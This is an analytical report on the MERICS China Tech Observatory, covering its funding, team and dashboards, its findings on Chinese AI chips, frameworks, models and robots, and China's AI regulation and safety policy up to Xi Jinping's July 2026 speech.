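# The MERICS China Tech Observatory and its analysis of Chinese AI

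## What is the China Tech Observatory, and who runs it?

The China Tech Observatory is a research project that follows China's progress in six technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, has run it since September 2024 with a grant from the German federal research ministry. Its web pages are in English and open to anyone. The analysts write mainly for people in European governments and companies who have to decide where they should still cooperate with China.

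### The institute behind it

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, founded MERICS in 2013 and supplied 52.6 percent of its 2024 budget of 3,962,007.60 euros, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. The foundation is giving 12 million euros in total for 2024 to 2028. Most of the other large funders are governments. In 2024 the German government decided to add 500,000 euros a year for the institute as a whole, and the German Foreign Office, the Chancellery, the European Commission and two British ministries were among those that helped fund particular projects and publications. Another 240,232.58 euros came from 56 member organisations, 32 public and 24 private, which get privileged access to the institute's expertise.

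About thirty people work at MERICS under executive director Mikko Huotari. The Chinese government sanctioned the institute in March 2021, after the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over Xinjiang. It eased the sanctions in July 2025, when Huotari could travel to China again, so they were fully in place for most of the observatory's first year.

### Launch, money and term

In its press release for the launch on 26 September 2024, MERICS (2024) put the ministry's grant at around 460,000 euros over three years. The six technologies are AI, semiconductors, green technologies, digital connectivity, biotechnology and quantum technology. According to MERICS's *China Tech Observatory* page, all six are on the list of critical technologies that the European Commission adopted in October 2023 for its economic security policy, and MERICS wants the project to inform the risk assessments in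 those areas.

The grant is small, at about 153,000 euros a year. That is roughly 4 percent of MERICS's 2024 budget and less than a third of the general funding the German government now gives the institute each year. Divided evenly, it would provide some 25,000 euros a year for each technology, which is too little to staff a research department. The ministry is probably paying for part of the time of analysts whom MERICS employs anyway. Alexander Brown, for example, is on the team but also writes regularly for the institute's series on the Chinese economy and on industrial policy.

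At the launch, the German government and MERICS described the observatory's purpose a little differently. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then Germany's research minister, presented it as a tool to help the scientific community judge the risks of working with China. "We should not be naive in our dealings with the country," she said. Huotari spoke of decision-makers at home and abroad who need guidance for their research and investment projects. The team's publications since then are closer to Huotari's description. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) explains why the subject matters to policymakers trying to predict American export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China) and to companies that build Chinese technology into their products for the Chinese market. A university considering a joint laboratory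 would have to work out the implications for itself.

The project's three years, counted from its launch, end in September 2027, and there is no public sign of an extension. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026) still called the observatory a "three-year research project" in April 2026 and mentioned no further phase. Older and newer documents name the funder differently because it has changed its name since the launch, from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) to the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR).

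### The team

The table lists each person's field at the launch and their posts at MERICS then and in June 2026. The 2026 posts come from MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page.

| Person | Field in the observatory at the launch | Post in 2024 | Post in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonia Hmaidi | Project lead; semiconductors, operating systems, internet infrastructure | Senior Analyst | Head of Program (co-lead) |
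| Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau | Biotechnology, quantum technology | Head of Program | Lead Analyst |
| Wendy Chang | AI capabilities, semiconductors, green technologies | Analyst | Senior Analyst |
| Rebecca Arcesati | AI regulation, internet and communications technologies | Lead Analyst | Head of Program (co-lead) |
| Alexander Brown | Biotechnology, green technologies | Senior Analyst | Senior Analyst |
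| François Chimits | Data analysis | Senior Economist | Not on the page |
| Altynay Junusova | Not in the launch team | – | Analyst |

Three people therefore do most of the work on AI. Chang, a computer scientist, covers what Chinese AI systems can do, Arcesati covers the rules that govern them, and Hmaidi covers the chips they run on.

The project team probably had six members, although MERICS's press release announced a "five-member project team" before listing six people. MERICS may not have counted Chimits, whose job was to "support" the team with data. But in February 2025 the project page, also titled MERICS's *China Tech Observatory*, listed Hmaidi as team lead and five experts under her, including Chimits, so perhaps MERICS forgot to count the lead. The same page listed Claudia Wessling among the project's editors.

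Since the launch, Hmaidi and Arcesati have moved up to lead a MERICS programme together, while Groenewegen-Lau, who headed one at the time, is now a lead analyst. Junusova, whose subjects include space technology, quantum technology and critical minerals, has become one of the project's main authors, with her name on both of its long reports of 2026. Chimits's last byline among the institute's technology and industry publications dates from April 2025.

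Kai von Carnap's name also comes up in connection with the observatory, but he was not in the launch team. The confusion probably comes from *AI entanglements*, a MERICS report on European-Chinese collaboration in AI that he co-wrote with Arcesati, Chang and Hmaidi in November 2023, ten months before the observatory existed.

### Inside the AI dashboard

Each of the six technologies has a dashboard, a single web page that MERICS promised to keep current. The June 2026 copy of the AI dashboard, *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a four-paragraph assessment. It gives the team's overall judgement that China is strong in applications but depends on American technology for the fundamentals.

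Three charts follow. One compares consumer AI apps by monthly users, led by ByteDance's Doubao at 168 million. Another ranks open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The last shows the AI stack, the layers needed to build and run AI, with chips at the bottom, then the machine learning frameworks developers use to write and train models, then the models and their applications.

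A timeline below the charts begins with Huawei's release of its MindSpore framework in March 2020 and sorts events into technical developments and policy. The "Recent developments" section has seven short news items, each with its source, language and date, and most with a sentence on why the news matters. Six of the seven sources are in Chinese. This section is probably the most useful part of the page for readers who cannot read Chinese, since the items range from a draft rule on chatbots and children to a clean-up of the partner business at Huawei's cloud division, which few European newspapers would cover. The page ends with profiles of two state-backed research institutes, Shanghai AI Lab and Peng Cheng Lab, and the latter has military links.

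In its description of the project, MERICS promised data on research funding, scientific papers, patents, capital investment and technology trade. Hardly any of that is in the AI charts of the last two years. The closest is a chart of subsidies that some local governments give to companies developing large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). These subsidies are vouchers for computing time, worth 1 to 10 million yuan a year per organisation.

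An earlier copy of MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* page, from August 2025, included that chart alongside another that shows the uses and limits of such data. For the second chart, the analysts calculated the share of Chinese party and state documents each year that contained the term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能. The share had risen consistently since 2015 and reached 9 percent in 2024.

The chart measures official attention to AI by counting documents that mention it. A regulator's crackdown on illegal training data adds one document, as does a city's offer of computing vouchers, and a plan that mentions AI once in a list of promising industries counts as much as a national AI strategy. The count also depends on what the authorities choose to publish, and MERICS itself complains that online sources are disappearing. Still, an increase over nine years is good evidence that AI has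 moved from a specialist subject into the general business of government, and MERICS used the chart to illustrate "Beijing's focus on this technology". The chart does not measure how good Chinese models are. Readers in August 2025 had to look for that in a neighbouring chart, which showed Chinese models taking more places between June 2024 and January 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where volunteers compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which.

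The chart with the 9 percent figure was gone by June 2026. A page also titled MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, saved from the site's German address in April 2026, has a related chart that is arguably more informative. It shows which other subjects come up in policy documents about AI, such as the "real economy", security and supervision, which gives some idea of what officials want from the technology or fear about it.

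Put side by side, the three copies show how often the team gets round to the page.

| Copy | Newest item under "Recent developments" | Last entry in the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 16 May 2025 | June 2024 |
| April 2026, German address | 23 August 2025 | June 2024 |
| June 2026 | 21 January 2026 | January 2026 |

The team seems to refresh the news items every few months, perhaps along with the newsletter. In August 2025, however, almost a year into the project, the timeline still stopped three months before the project's launch. It had no entry for January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Nvidia's shares lost nearly 17 percent in a day, although one of the charts higher up the page dealt with DeepSeek. Some time before June 2026, the team filled in the missing nineteen months, including R1, but entered one item about DeepSeek's next model twice.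 The page at the German address probably lagged behind the English one, so the April copy is weak evidence that the main page was still out of date that spring.

The four-paragraph assessment at the top is word for word the same in August 2025 and June 2026. It names SenseTime and Megvii, two computer vision firms, as China's household names in applied AI, and leaves out DeepSeek. Anyone who quotes it as MERICS's view in 2026 is quoting a judgement from August 2025 or earlier.

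Other dashboards can be even older. A May 2026 copy of MERICS's *Digital connectivity* dashboard listed first among its recent developments a satellite launch that a Chinese newspaper had reported on 9 August 2025.

### Newsletter, comments and events

MERICS planned to send subscribers the updates in a quarterly newsletter. The first issue, *Chinese LLMs + Weight-loss drugs + Chinese telcos build AI models*, came out on the day of the launch. It opens with a piece on the Communist Party's economic plans, followed by three short analyses, one for each subject in the title, which each end with a quotation from a team member. The issue then covers news on all six technologies, sorted into technical progress, domestic dynamics and foreign involvement, and ends with a profile of Huawei.

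The profile mistakenly credits Huawei with "its own AI framework, PaddlePaddle". PaddlePaddle is made by Huawei's competitor Baidu, and Huawei's own framework is called MindSpore. Chang and colleagues name both correctly in their July 2025 report. The mistake is small, but it is a reason to prefer the long reports to the newsletter for facts of this kind.

Later analyses also appeared as separate comments on the MERICS website. MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* list, in a version that runs to the end of July 2026, includes groups of short technology comments by the team from 13 December 2024, 20 March and 4 December 2025, and 4 March and 3 June 2026. These dates are about three months apart, except for a gap between March and December 2025. The dashboard included news from May and August of that year, so newsletters may well have gone out without separate comments.

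MERICS's *China's swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US*, a comment published on 3 June 2026, covers a lot in a two-minute read. Junusova reports that China had approved an implant that helps people with spinal cord injuries move a robotic glove, describes the state funding and international standards behind it, and advises Europe to invest more. The page carries the ministry's logo and the observatory's newsletter form. On the same day, Chang published a comment on the competition strategy of China's AI industry, and Hmaidi published one on memory chips.

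The events are harder to follow from outside. MERICS planned an annual data conference and a series of internal workshops to bring China specialists together with technology experts, and policymakers with people from business. The invitation to the first conference, MERICS's *CTO Data Conference*, calls it the first of three and names Jessica Batke of the online magazine ChinaFile as a partner. Researchers, journalists and think tank staff were to discuss how to keep collecting data from China as official sources close or disappear. MERICS's *Digital China* page lists a data conference in Berlin on 23 October 2025 and a members-only event on the AI report on 22 July, the day the report came out.

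### The long reports, and what belongs to the project

The observatory's most substantial output is a handful of long reports. The reliable way to identify one is by a statement near the front that describes the observatory and names the ministry as its funder. A byline isn't enough, because the same analysts also write for the rest of MERICS.

Four reports carry the China Tech Observatory name. The earliest, by Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau, covers quantum technology. MERICS (2024) published it on 12 December 2024, and the page for the accompanying MERICS podcast, *China and the race for quantum leadership*, confirms its connection to the Observatory. A report by Chang and colleagues on self-reliance in AI, the Chinese government's aim of doing without foreign suppliers who could cut it off, followed on 22 July 2025. *Orbital Geopolitics* (Junusova, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2026), published on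 11 February 2026, covers satellite internet. The most recent report, by Chang and colleagues, came out on 30 April 2026 and covers embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, as in robots.

*Lab leader, market ascender*, MERICS's biotechnology report of 24 April 2025, is probably part of the observatory project, though this is unconfirmed. Biotechnology is one of the observatory's six subjects, and Brown and Groenewegen-Lau, who wrote the report, are the two people MERICS assigned to that subject at the launch. But the web version lacks the statement about the observatory and the ministry.

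Earlier work by the same people is clearly not part of the Observatory. Hmaidi's report on Huawei's role in the chip supply chain dates from April 2024 and Arcesati's report on China's AI development model from May 2024, both some months before the ministry's project began.

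## What has it found about China's AI capabilities?

The observatory's main finding is that Chinese companies build AI models nearly as good as the best American ones, but depend on American chips and software to do it. The fullest account is the July 2025 report on self-reliance by Wendy Chang, Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi, which examines the AI stack layer by layer, from chips through machine learning frameworks to models and their applications. Full self-reliance would require Chinese versions of all three layers.

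### Chips

The Chinese government set up a semiconductor investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. Chang and colleagues put its first phase at 139 billion yuan (CNY), its second at 204 billion and its third, announced in 2024, at 340 billion. The total of 683 billion is close to the "more than CNY 686 billion" on the observatory's chip dashboard, *Semiconductors*. However, the dashboard's timeline wrongly lists the second phase at 2 trillion yuan and the third at 3.4 trillion, ten times too much, although the euro amounts next to them are about right.

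Several Chinese companies can now design AI chips, but only one, SMIC, can manufacture at 7 nanometres, the most advanced generation China produces. Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlun compete for SMIC's limited capacity, and Huawei has access to up to 70 percent of it. The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Chinese factories could not yet supply it in July 2025, and Huawei had reportedly stockpiled supplies from South Korea before export controls took effect. Chinese memory makers have grown since then. Hmaidi wrote for MERICS in June 2026 that CXMT had 5 percent of the world market for ordinary working memory in 2025, but its chips are still not at the cutting edge for AI.

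Huawei's 910B chip roughly matches Nvidia's A100 in its specifications, and the newer 910C is two 910B processors in one package. Software limits their usefulness in practice. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is much less mature. Chang and colleagues describe frequent crashes, and a model that runs on the 910B will need significant changes to run on a later Huawei chip. DeepSeek considered the 910C inadequate for training its models.

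They also write that Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20 chips in China in 2024, compared with Huawei's 200,000 AI chips. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China under the export controls of the time. These numbers are doubtful because their source, a Reuters story from May 2024, could not have included a count for the whole year.

 The figures are probably forecasts.

Better figures are available for 2025, when suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China, according to SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them, or 55 percent, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million. Card counts understate Nvidia's lead in computing power, but the domestic share of about 41 percent is far higher than the 2024 figures suggest.

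MERICS's estimate that SMIC is roughly five years behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also depends on the date. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei in 2023. TSMC has introduced several newer processes since, so the lag may well be longer now. Outsiders can't be sure, because American sanctions give Chinese companies a reason to hide their progress. Hmaidi made this point before the observatory existed, in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China’s Semiconductor Supply Chain* (IGCC and MERICS, 2024).

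### Frameworks

The world's leading AI frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, both come from American companies. Baidu's PaddlePaddle has a fair number of users in Chinese industry, but Huawei's MindSpore has struggled. On 1 April 2025 Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese site where developers share code, and got 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow.

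Search results are a crude measure because they don't show whether anyone still uses the code. But MindSpore should do unusually well on Gitee, where Huawei develops it, and it still trails by almost fifteen to one. Huawei has therefore hedged by joining the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writing extensions that let the American frameworks run on its chips.

This dependence is much less dangerous than the one on chips. Both American frameworks have open-source licences that let anyone use and change the code, and Chang and colleagues think it unlikely that the US government could cut China off from them.

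### Models

In March 2025 DeepSeek-R1 ranked sixth on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max ranked tenth, and five of the top twenty models were Chinese. On SuperCLUE, which tests models in Chinese, R1 came second to OpenAI's o3-mini. Chang and colleagues concluded that China was "closing in on the US".

They give several reasons for this. Foreign chatbots are largely absent from the Chinese market, so local companies faced little foreign competition. Chinese developers could also learn from open-weight models, especially Meta's Llama series. Developers can adapt such a model, but without the training code and data they cannot recreate it or check what data it was trained on. DeepSeek then combined existing techniques to save computation. It used a form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to each other) that needs less memory, stored numbers in a shorter format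 during training, and split the model into "experts" so that only some run at a time.

Running a popular model is a separate problem. SuperCLUE tested platforms offering R1 in February 2025 and found that many Chinese ones answered slowly, incompletely or not at all, while the American companies Perplexity and together.ai did best. Yet up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity reportedly stood unused around then. China seems to have had plenty of data centres but too few good chips in the right places. Demand has since risen sharply. Caixin's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) described a battle over computing power in July 2026, as coding tools and AI agents used far more tokens (the small units of text that models process) than executives had expected.

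### Is state support heaviest at the bottom?

Chang and colleagues' central claim is that the state helps the lower layers of the stack most and the top layer least. Funding for chips and models is consistent with this. The Big Fund for chips totals 683 billion yuan, while the main direct aid they found for models is vouchers for computing time, which typically cover 20 to 50 percent of a startup's costs. Shenzhen offers the most, up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies. A national AI investment fund began in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, less than a fifth of the Big Fund's third phase.

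The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Big Fund pays for the whole semiconductor industry, only part of which relates to AI. Chip factories also cost far more than software, so the state would have to spend more on them even if it gave both equal priority. An earlier MERICS chip dashboard shows that high costs largely kept venture capital out of semiconductors until 2018. For a startup, meanwhile, a voucher for half its computing bill is generous.

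These sums leave out some state support for AI models. State-backed laboratories train models and produce startups, and public money funds data centres. In a 2024 brief for IGCC and MERICS on China's AI development model, Arcesati herself examined a "whole-of-nation" approach to foundation models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the state mostly stands back.

The claim that state support falls steadily from one layer to the next is weakest for frameworks, the middle layer. Chang and colleagues list frameworks among the layers where support is concentrated, but they give no figure for that support and write that the government has entrusted the work to big technology companies. Their evidence shows only that the state spends far more on chips than on models.

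### Robots

China's position in robotics is almost the reverse, with strong hardware and weaker software. In their April 2026 report on embodied AI, Chang and colleagues write that China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. Annual production of ordinary industrial robots was 556,000.

The hardware advantage comes largely from electric cars, whose batteries, cameras and sensors also work in robots. But foreign companies still lead in some components. Schaeffler of Germany and the Japanese companies THK and NSK, for example, supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning.

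Most major Chinese robot makers rely on Nvidia in some way. Its Jetson modules serve as the robots' onboard computers, and its Isaac software lets developers train robots in simulation before using them in the real world. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest Jetson module. US export controls have concentrated on chips for data centres, but Chang and colleagues warn that they could extend to robot chips as these become more powerful.

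MERICS analysts are sceptical of videos of humanoids dancing and kickboxing, because the robots are usually following a preset program or being controlled by a human operator. Developers hope to do better with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement. The Chinese company Galbot still uses separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work, so a robot that can do all kinds of jobs is some way off.

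The report takes its estimate of when humanoids will pay for themselves from Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker. If a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants the money back in two years, the robot can cost at most 160,000 yuan. Industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, so they would take 3.75 to 6.25 years to pay for themselves. Their price would have to fall by 47 to 68 percent to meet the two-year target.

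This assumes that one robot replaces one worker. But the report quotes UBTech's founder, who said humanoids in factories were "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, a robot saves only 40,000 yuan a year, which lowers the break-even price to 80,000 yuan and means prices must fall by 73 to 84 percent. A second daily shift could make up the difference, but repairs and electricity would add to the cost. Price isn't the only obstacle. Unitree's G1 costs about 11,650 euros (roughly 95,000 yuan), which is already below Guotai's threshold, yet most humanoids still do limited jobs in small trials.

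### How far behind are Chinese models now?

Some analysts compare test scores and give the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports one such figure, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports another from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports a third. Others estimate how much earlier American models reached the same level. The research group Epoch AI does this, and *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, includes its figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests.

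| Published | Source of the figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7 percent |
| May 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent in June, 9 percent in May |
| August 2026 | Epoch AI, cited by BOFIT | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | about 3 percent |

The gap in months is more informative than the gap in scores, because good models all score near the top on easier tests. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On abstract puzzles that are not public, it scored 46 percent, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

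By this measure, "closing in" overstates China's progress. Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, so Chinese developers have mostly kept pace with advances at the frontier. The best sign of narrowing is a separate Epoch AI comparison, in which the best open-weight models, most of them now Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is probably wider in some fields. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks.

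### How the forecasts have held up

Chang's first comment on the subject, MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, dates from September 2024, when China had approved 117 language models. She worried that many of them relied on Llama and that Washington might restrict open-source models as well as chips. Her worry about software now looks misplaced. By her own account, the seven best open-weight models were all Chinese by June 2026, and BOFIT found in August that four of the top five were Chinese.

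The July 2025 report also predicted that fewer companies would train their own models. This was reasonable, since 01.AI had announced that it would stop and Moonshot was exploring more specialised uses. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a "rotating cast of dozens" of strong Chinese developers.

*DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*, by Groenewegen-Lau, made a gloomier forecast in April 2025, predicting that the number of technology "unicorns", private companies worth at least a billion dollars, would continue to decline. Venture capital investment in China had fallen 32 percent in 2024 to 33 billion dollars, less than in Europe and about a fifth of the American total. Groenewegen-Lau is on the observatory team, but the piece first appeared in Science Business and doesn't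 carry the ministry's logo, so it belongs to MERICS's other work.

A year later, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reported a boom in Chinese AI share listings. The boom doesn't show whether the forecast about unicorns was right, and Groenewegen-Lau was right that money is scarcer in China. Private AI investment was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the US, according to Stanford's latest figures. But Chinese models have kept up despite weak venture capital, partly because large companies can pay for AI themselves. Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, much of it in cloud computing and data centres.

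MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy* (Chang, June 2026) argued that Chinese companies were trying to win users with cheap, widely available models instead of competing to build the best ones. Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, support this. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models passed American ones there in weekly token use in early March. By August, they had more than four times the American volume, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. However, free offers caused part of the rise, and OpenRouter's users may care more about price than most customers.

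Chang says DeepSeek V4 cost a "mere fraction" of its North American competitors, which is true of the most expensive ones. CAISI made a fairer comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Much of the saving over the most expensive models therefore comes from using a less capable one.

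Her judgements on chips have held up best. In MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* (December 2025), she called the push for Chinese chips "a giant bet" and expected SMIC's limited capacity to hold it back. The government had just barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres, according to a Reuters report cited in MERICS's *China Essentials* (2025). Yet in January 2026 the government let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

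Chang called this "a reality check" in MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, published that March. She estimated that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the H20, which made the order equivalent to at least 2.4 million H20s. Demand continued afterwards. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) includes a Chinese news report from June that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly.

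*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the chip export controls have made limited progress towards constraining Chinese AI and have clearly accelerated the drive for self-reliance. One reason for the limited progress is that Chinese companies found ways round the controls. In July 2025 Chang and colleagues listed stockpiles, smuggling and remote access through cloud providers, and warned that Washington could tighten the rules.

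The US has now restricted remote access to advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts Chinese models' possible lag at up to nine months, only a month more than CAISI measured in April. All the measurements in the table predate the rule.

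## What does it say about China's AI rules and safety policy?

The observatory covers Chinese AI regulation mostly in the timeline on its AI dashboard, where each entry is a sentence or two. It has no long report on the subject. The entries show how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech, started by regulating the algorithms behind news feeds and within two years was deciding which chatbots the public could use.

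### From filing algorithms to approving chatbots

In December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies required companies to file their algorithms for review. MERICS attributes this to concern about how algorithms spread content and make decisions. A filing portal opened in August 2022, at first for recommender engines, the software that chooses what a user sees next. Rules on synthetic (AI-generated) content followed in November 2022, because the government was worried about deepfakes. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so China already had rules for AI-generated content when the chatbot boom began.

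The CAC could therefore move quickly after Baidu announced its ERNIE Bot in March 2023. In April it published draft rules on generative AI that built on the synthetic content rules. The final version, issued in July, required public chatbots and their underlying models to pass a review, which the observatory calls "a de-facto licensing regime".

The review grew out of the filing portal, and filing normally means only giving the authorities information. But a company that fails the review can't offer its chatbot to the public, so in practice the CAC grants or refuses a licence.

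The team sees controlling content as the main purpose of the regulator, the CAC, and says the April draft reflected its "focus on controlling online content". But the government also wants an AI industry. In August 2023, a month after publishing the final rules, the CAC approved ERNIE Bot and ten other models. The observatory described this as a "balancing act between security and development" and concluded that censorship was not an insurmountable obstacle for Chinese developers. That judgement has held up, since China had approved more than a hundred models by September 2024. However, the dashboard doesn't cover what the CAC tests for, how long a review takes or how many models fail, so readers can't tell how much the system burdens companies.

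The newest rules on the timeline, proposed in December 2025, are meant to protect children from harmful chatbot content, such as encouragement to gamble or commit violence. If a conversation turned to self-harm or violence, the company would have to detect it, bring in a human operator immediately and notify the child's guardian. The proposal is closer to consumer protection than to censorship. The timeline ends a month later, so it doesn't cover what happened to the proposal.

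It also doesn't cover later developments on a general AI law. In August 2023, after the government had put legislation on its work plan, a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recommended what such a law should contain. Almost three years later, President Xi Jinping was still calling for new AI laws, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published by Stanford University's DigiChina project.

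### How much of it is about safety?

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official promise of "AI safety" can therefore mean protection from dangerous machines, hackers or politically unwelcome content, depending on the context.

Two entries on the timeline matter most here. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, which the observatory took as a sign that China shared other countries' concern about the risks. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that set economic policy, the Communist Party's Central Committee promised oversight mechanisms for AI safety. The observatory called this "the most official sign to date" that the issue was rising in importance. The plenum's promise is probably the stronger evidence, because party resolutions, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, direct the work of Chinese ministries.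 But it is unclear from the promise whether the party meant safety or security, since *anquan* can mean either.

Catastrophic risk gets little space overall. The June 2026 timeline has 41 different entries, and six of them concern AI safety in a broad sense:

- the Bletchley Declaration
- a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024
- US-Chinese talks in Geneva that May
- the Third Plenum
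- the Paris AI summit of February 2025
- a defence white paper of November 2025 on the growing risks of military AI

Only the entry on the scientists' meeting mentions existential risk. Five entries are about American restrictions or China's efforts to do without American technology, and another sixteen are about the products and business of Chinese companies and laboratories. The April 2026 report on embodied AI is also mostly about industry, though Chang and colleagues warn in it that capability is "vastly outpacing safety research" and that the risks will grow as AI connects to power grids and military systems. This emphasis fits the project's purpose, which is to take stock of China's technological progress.

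The main exception is MERICS's *Profile* of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Rebecca Arcesati wrote for the observatory in December 2024. The government-backed laboratory develops advanced AI and researches how to make it safe. It has published tests of whether language models follow human values, withstand attempts to trick them, and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction. Its director, Zhou Bowen, a former chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group, wants to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but has also called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety.

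Arcesati wrote the profile a few weeks after the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the EU had met for the first time, without China. She expected the laboratory to be important whether China chose a single institute or a network of them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies whose work is similar to that of the British and American institutes, also includes the laboratory because of its technical research, evaluations and international cooperation.

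She recommended that Europe engage with the laboratory, partly because the European AI Office lacks the lab's technical depth. Her case is reasonable but incomplete, because the profile doesn't discuss what a state-backed developer of advanced AI might gain from its European partners. Yet the German research minister had asked for help with that kind of judgement when the observatory began.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

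Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he attended in person. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that he complained about the "overstretching" of national security, a criticism of American limits on sharing technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised AI that is "safe, secure and controllable" in its summary of the speech.

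Arcesati was more interested in another term, *shikong*, or "loss of control". "Controllable" has long been common in Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that behave in ways people did not intend. Xi had used the term in January about future technologies in general, but she knew of no earlier time he had applied it specifically to AI.

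Even so, she thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power. She was similarly cautious about reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. Fear of misaligned AI could explain such a step, but so could fear of leaking know-how. Her analysis appeared in DigiChina's collection, and MERICS lists it as an external publication, so it isn't observatory output. Four days later, MERICS published a separate comment by her on the speech.

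Other specialists disagree about how much has changed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu argued that officials could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu argued, China has to address it if it wants to lead internationally. Schaefer expected more testing of models' capabilities before release.

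*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, gives two different impressions of the conference. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still means mainly security and control of information. Chinese developers generally treat it as compliance, and Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress. Paul Triolo was more impressed by a growing network of institutions that evaluate AI for safety, and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me".

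The newsletter AI Safety in China also gives a more favourable account. Its *2024 in Review* notes that Premier Li Qiang called human control of AI a red line in January 2024, two and a half years before Xi's speech. That July, China published a declaration in Shanghai that called for preventing terrorists and hackers from misusing AI. A later issue notes that Chinese government bodies have also mentioned biological and nuclear risks from AI.

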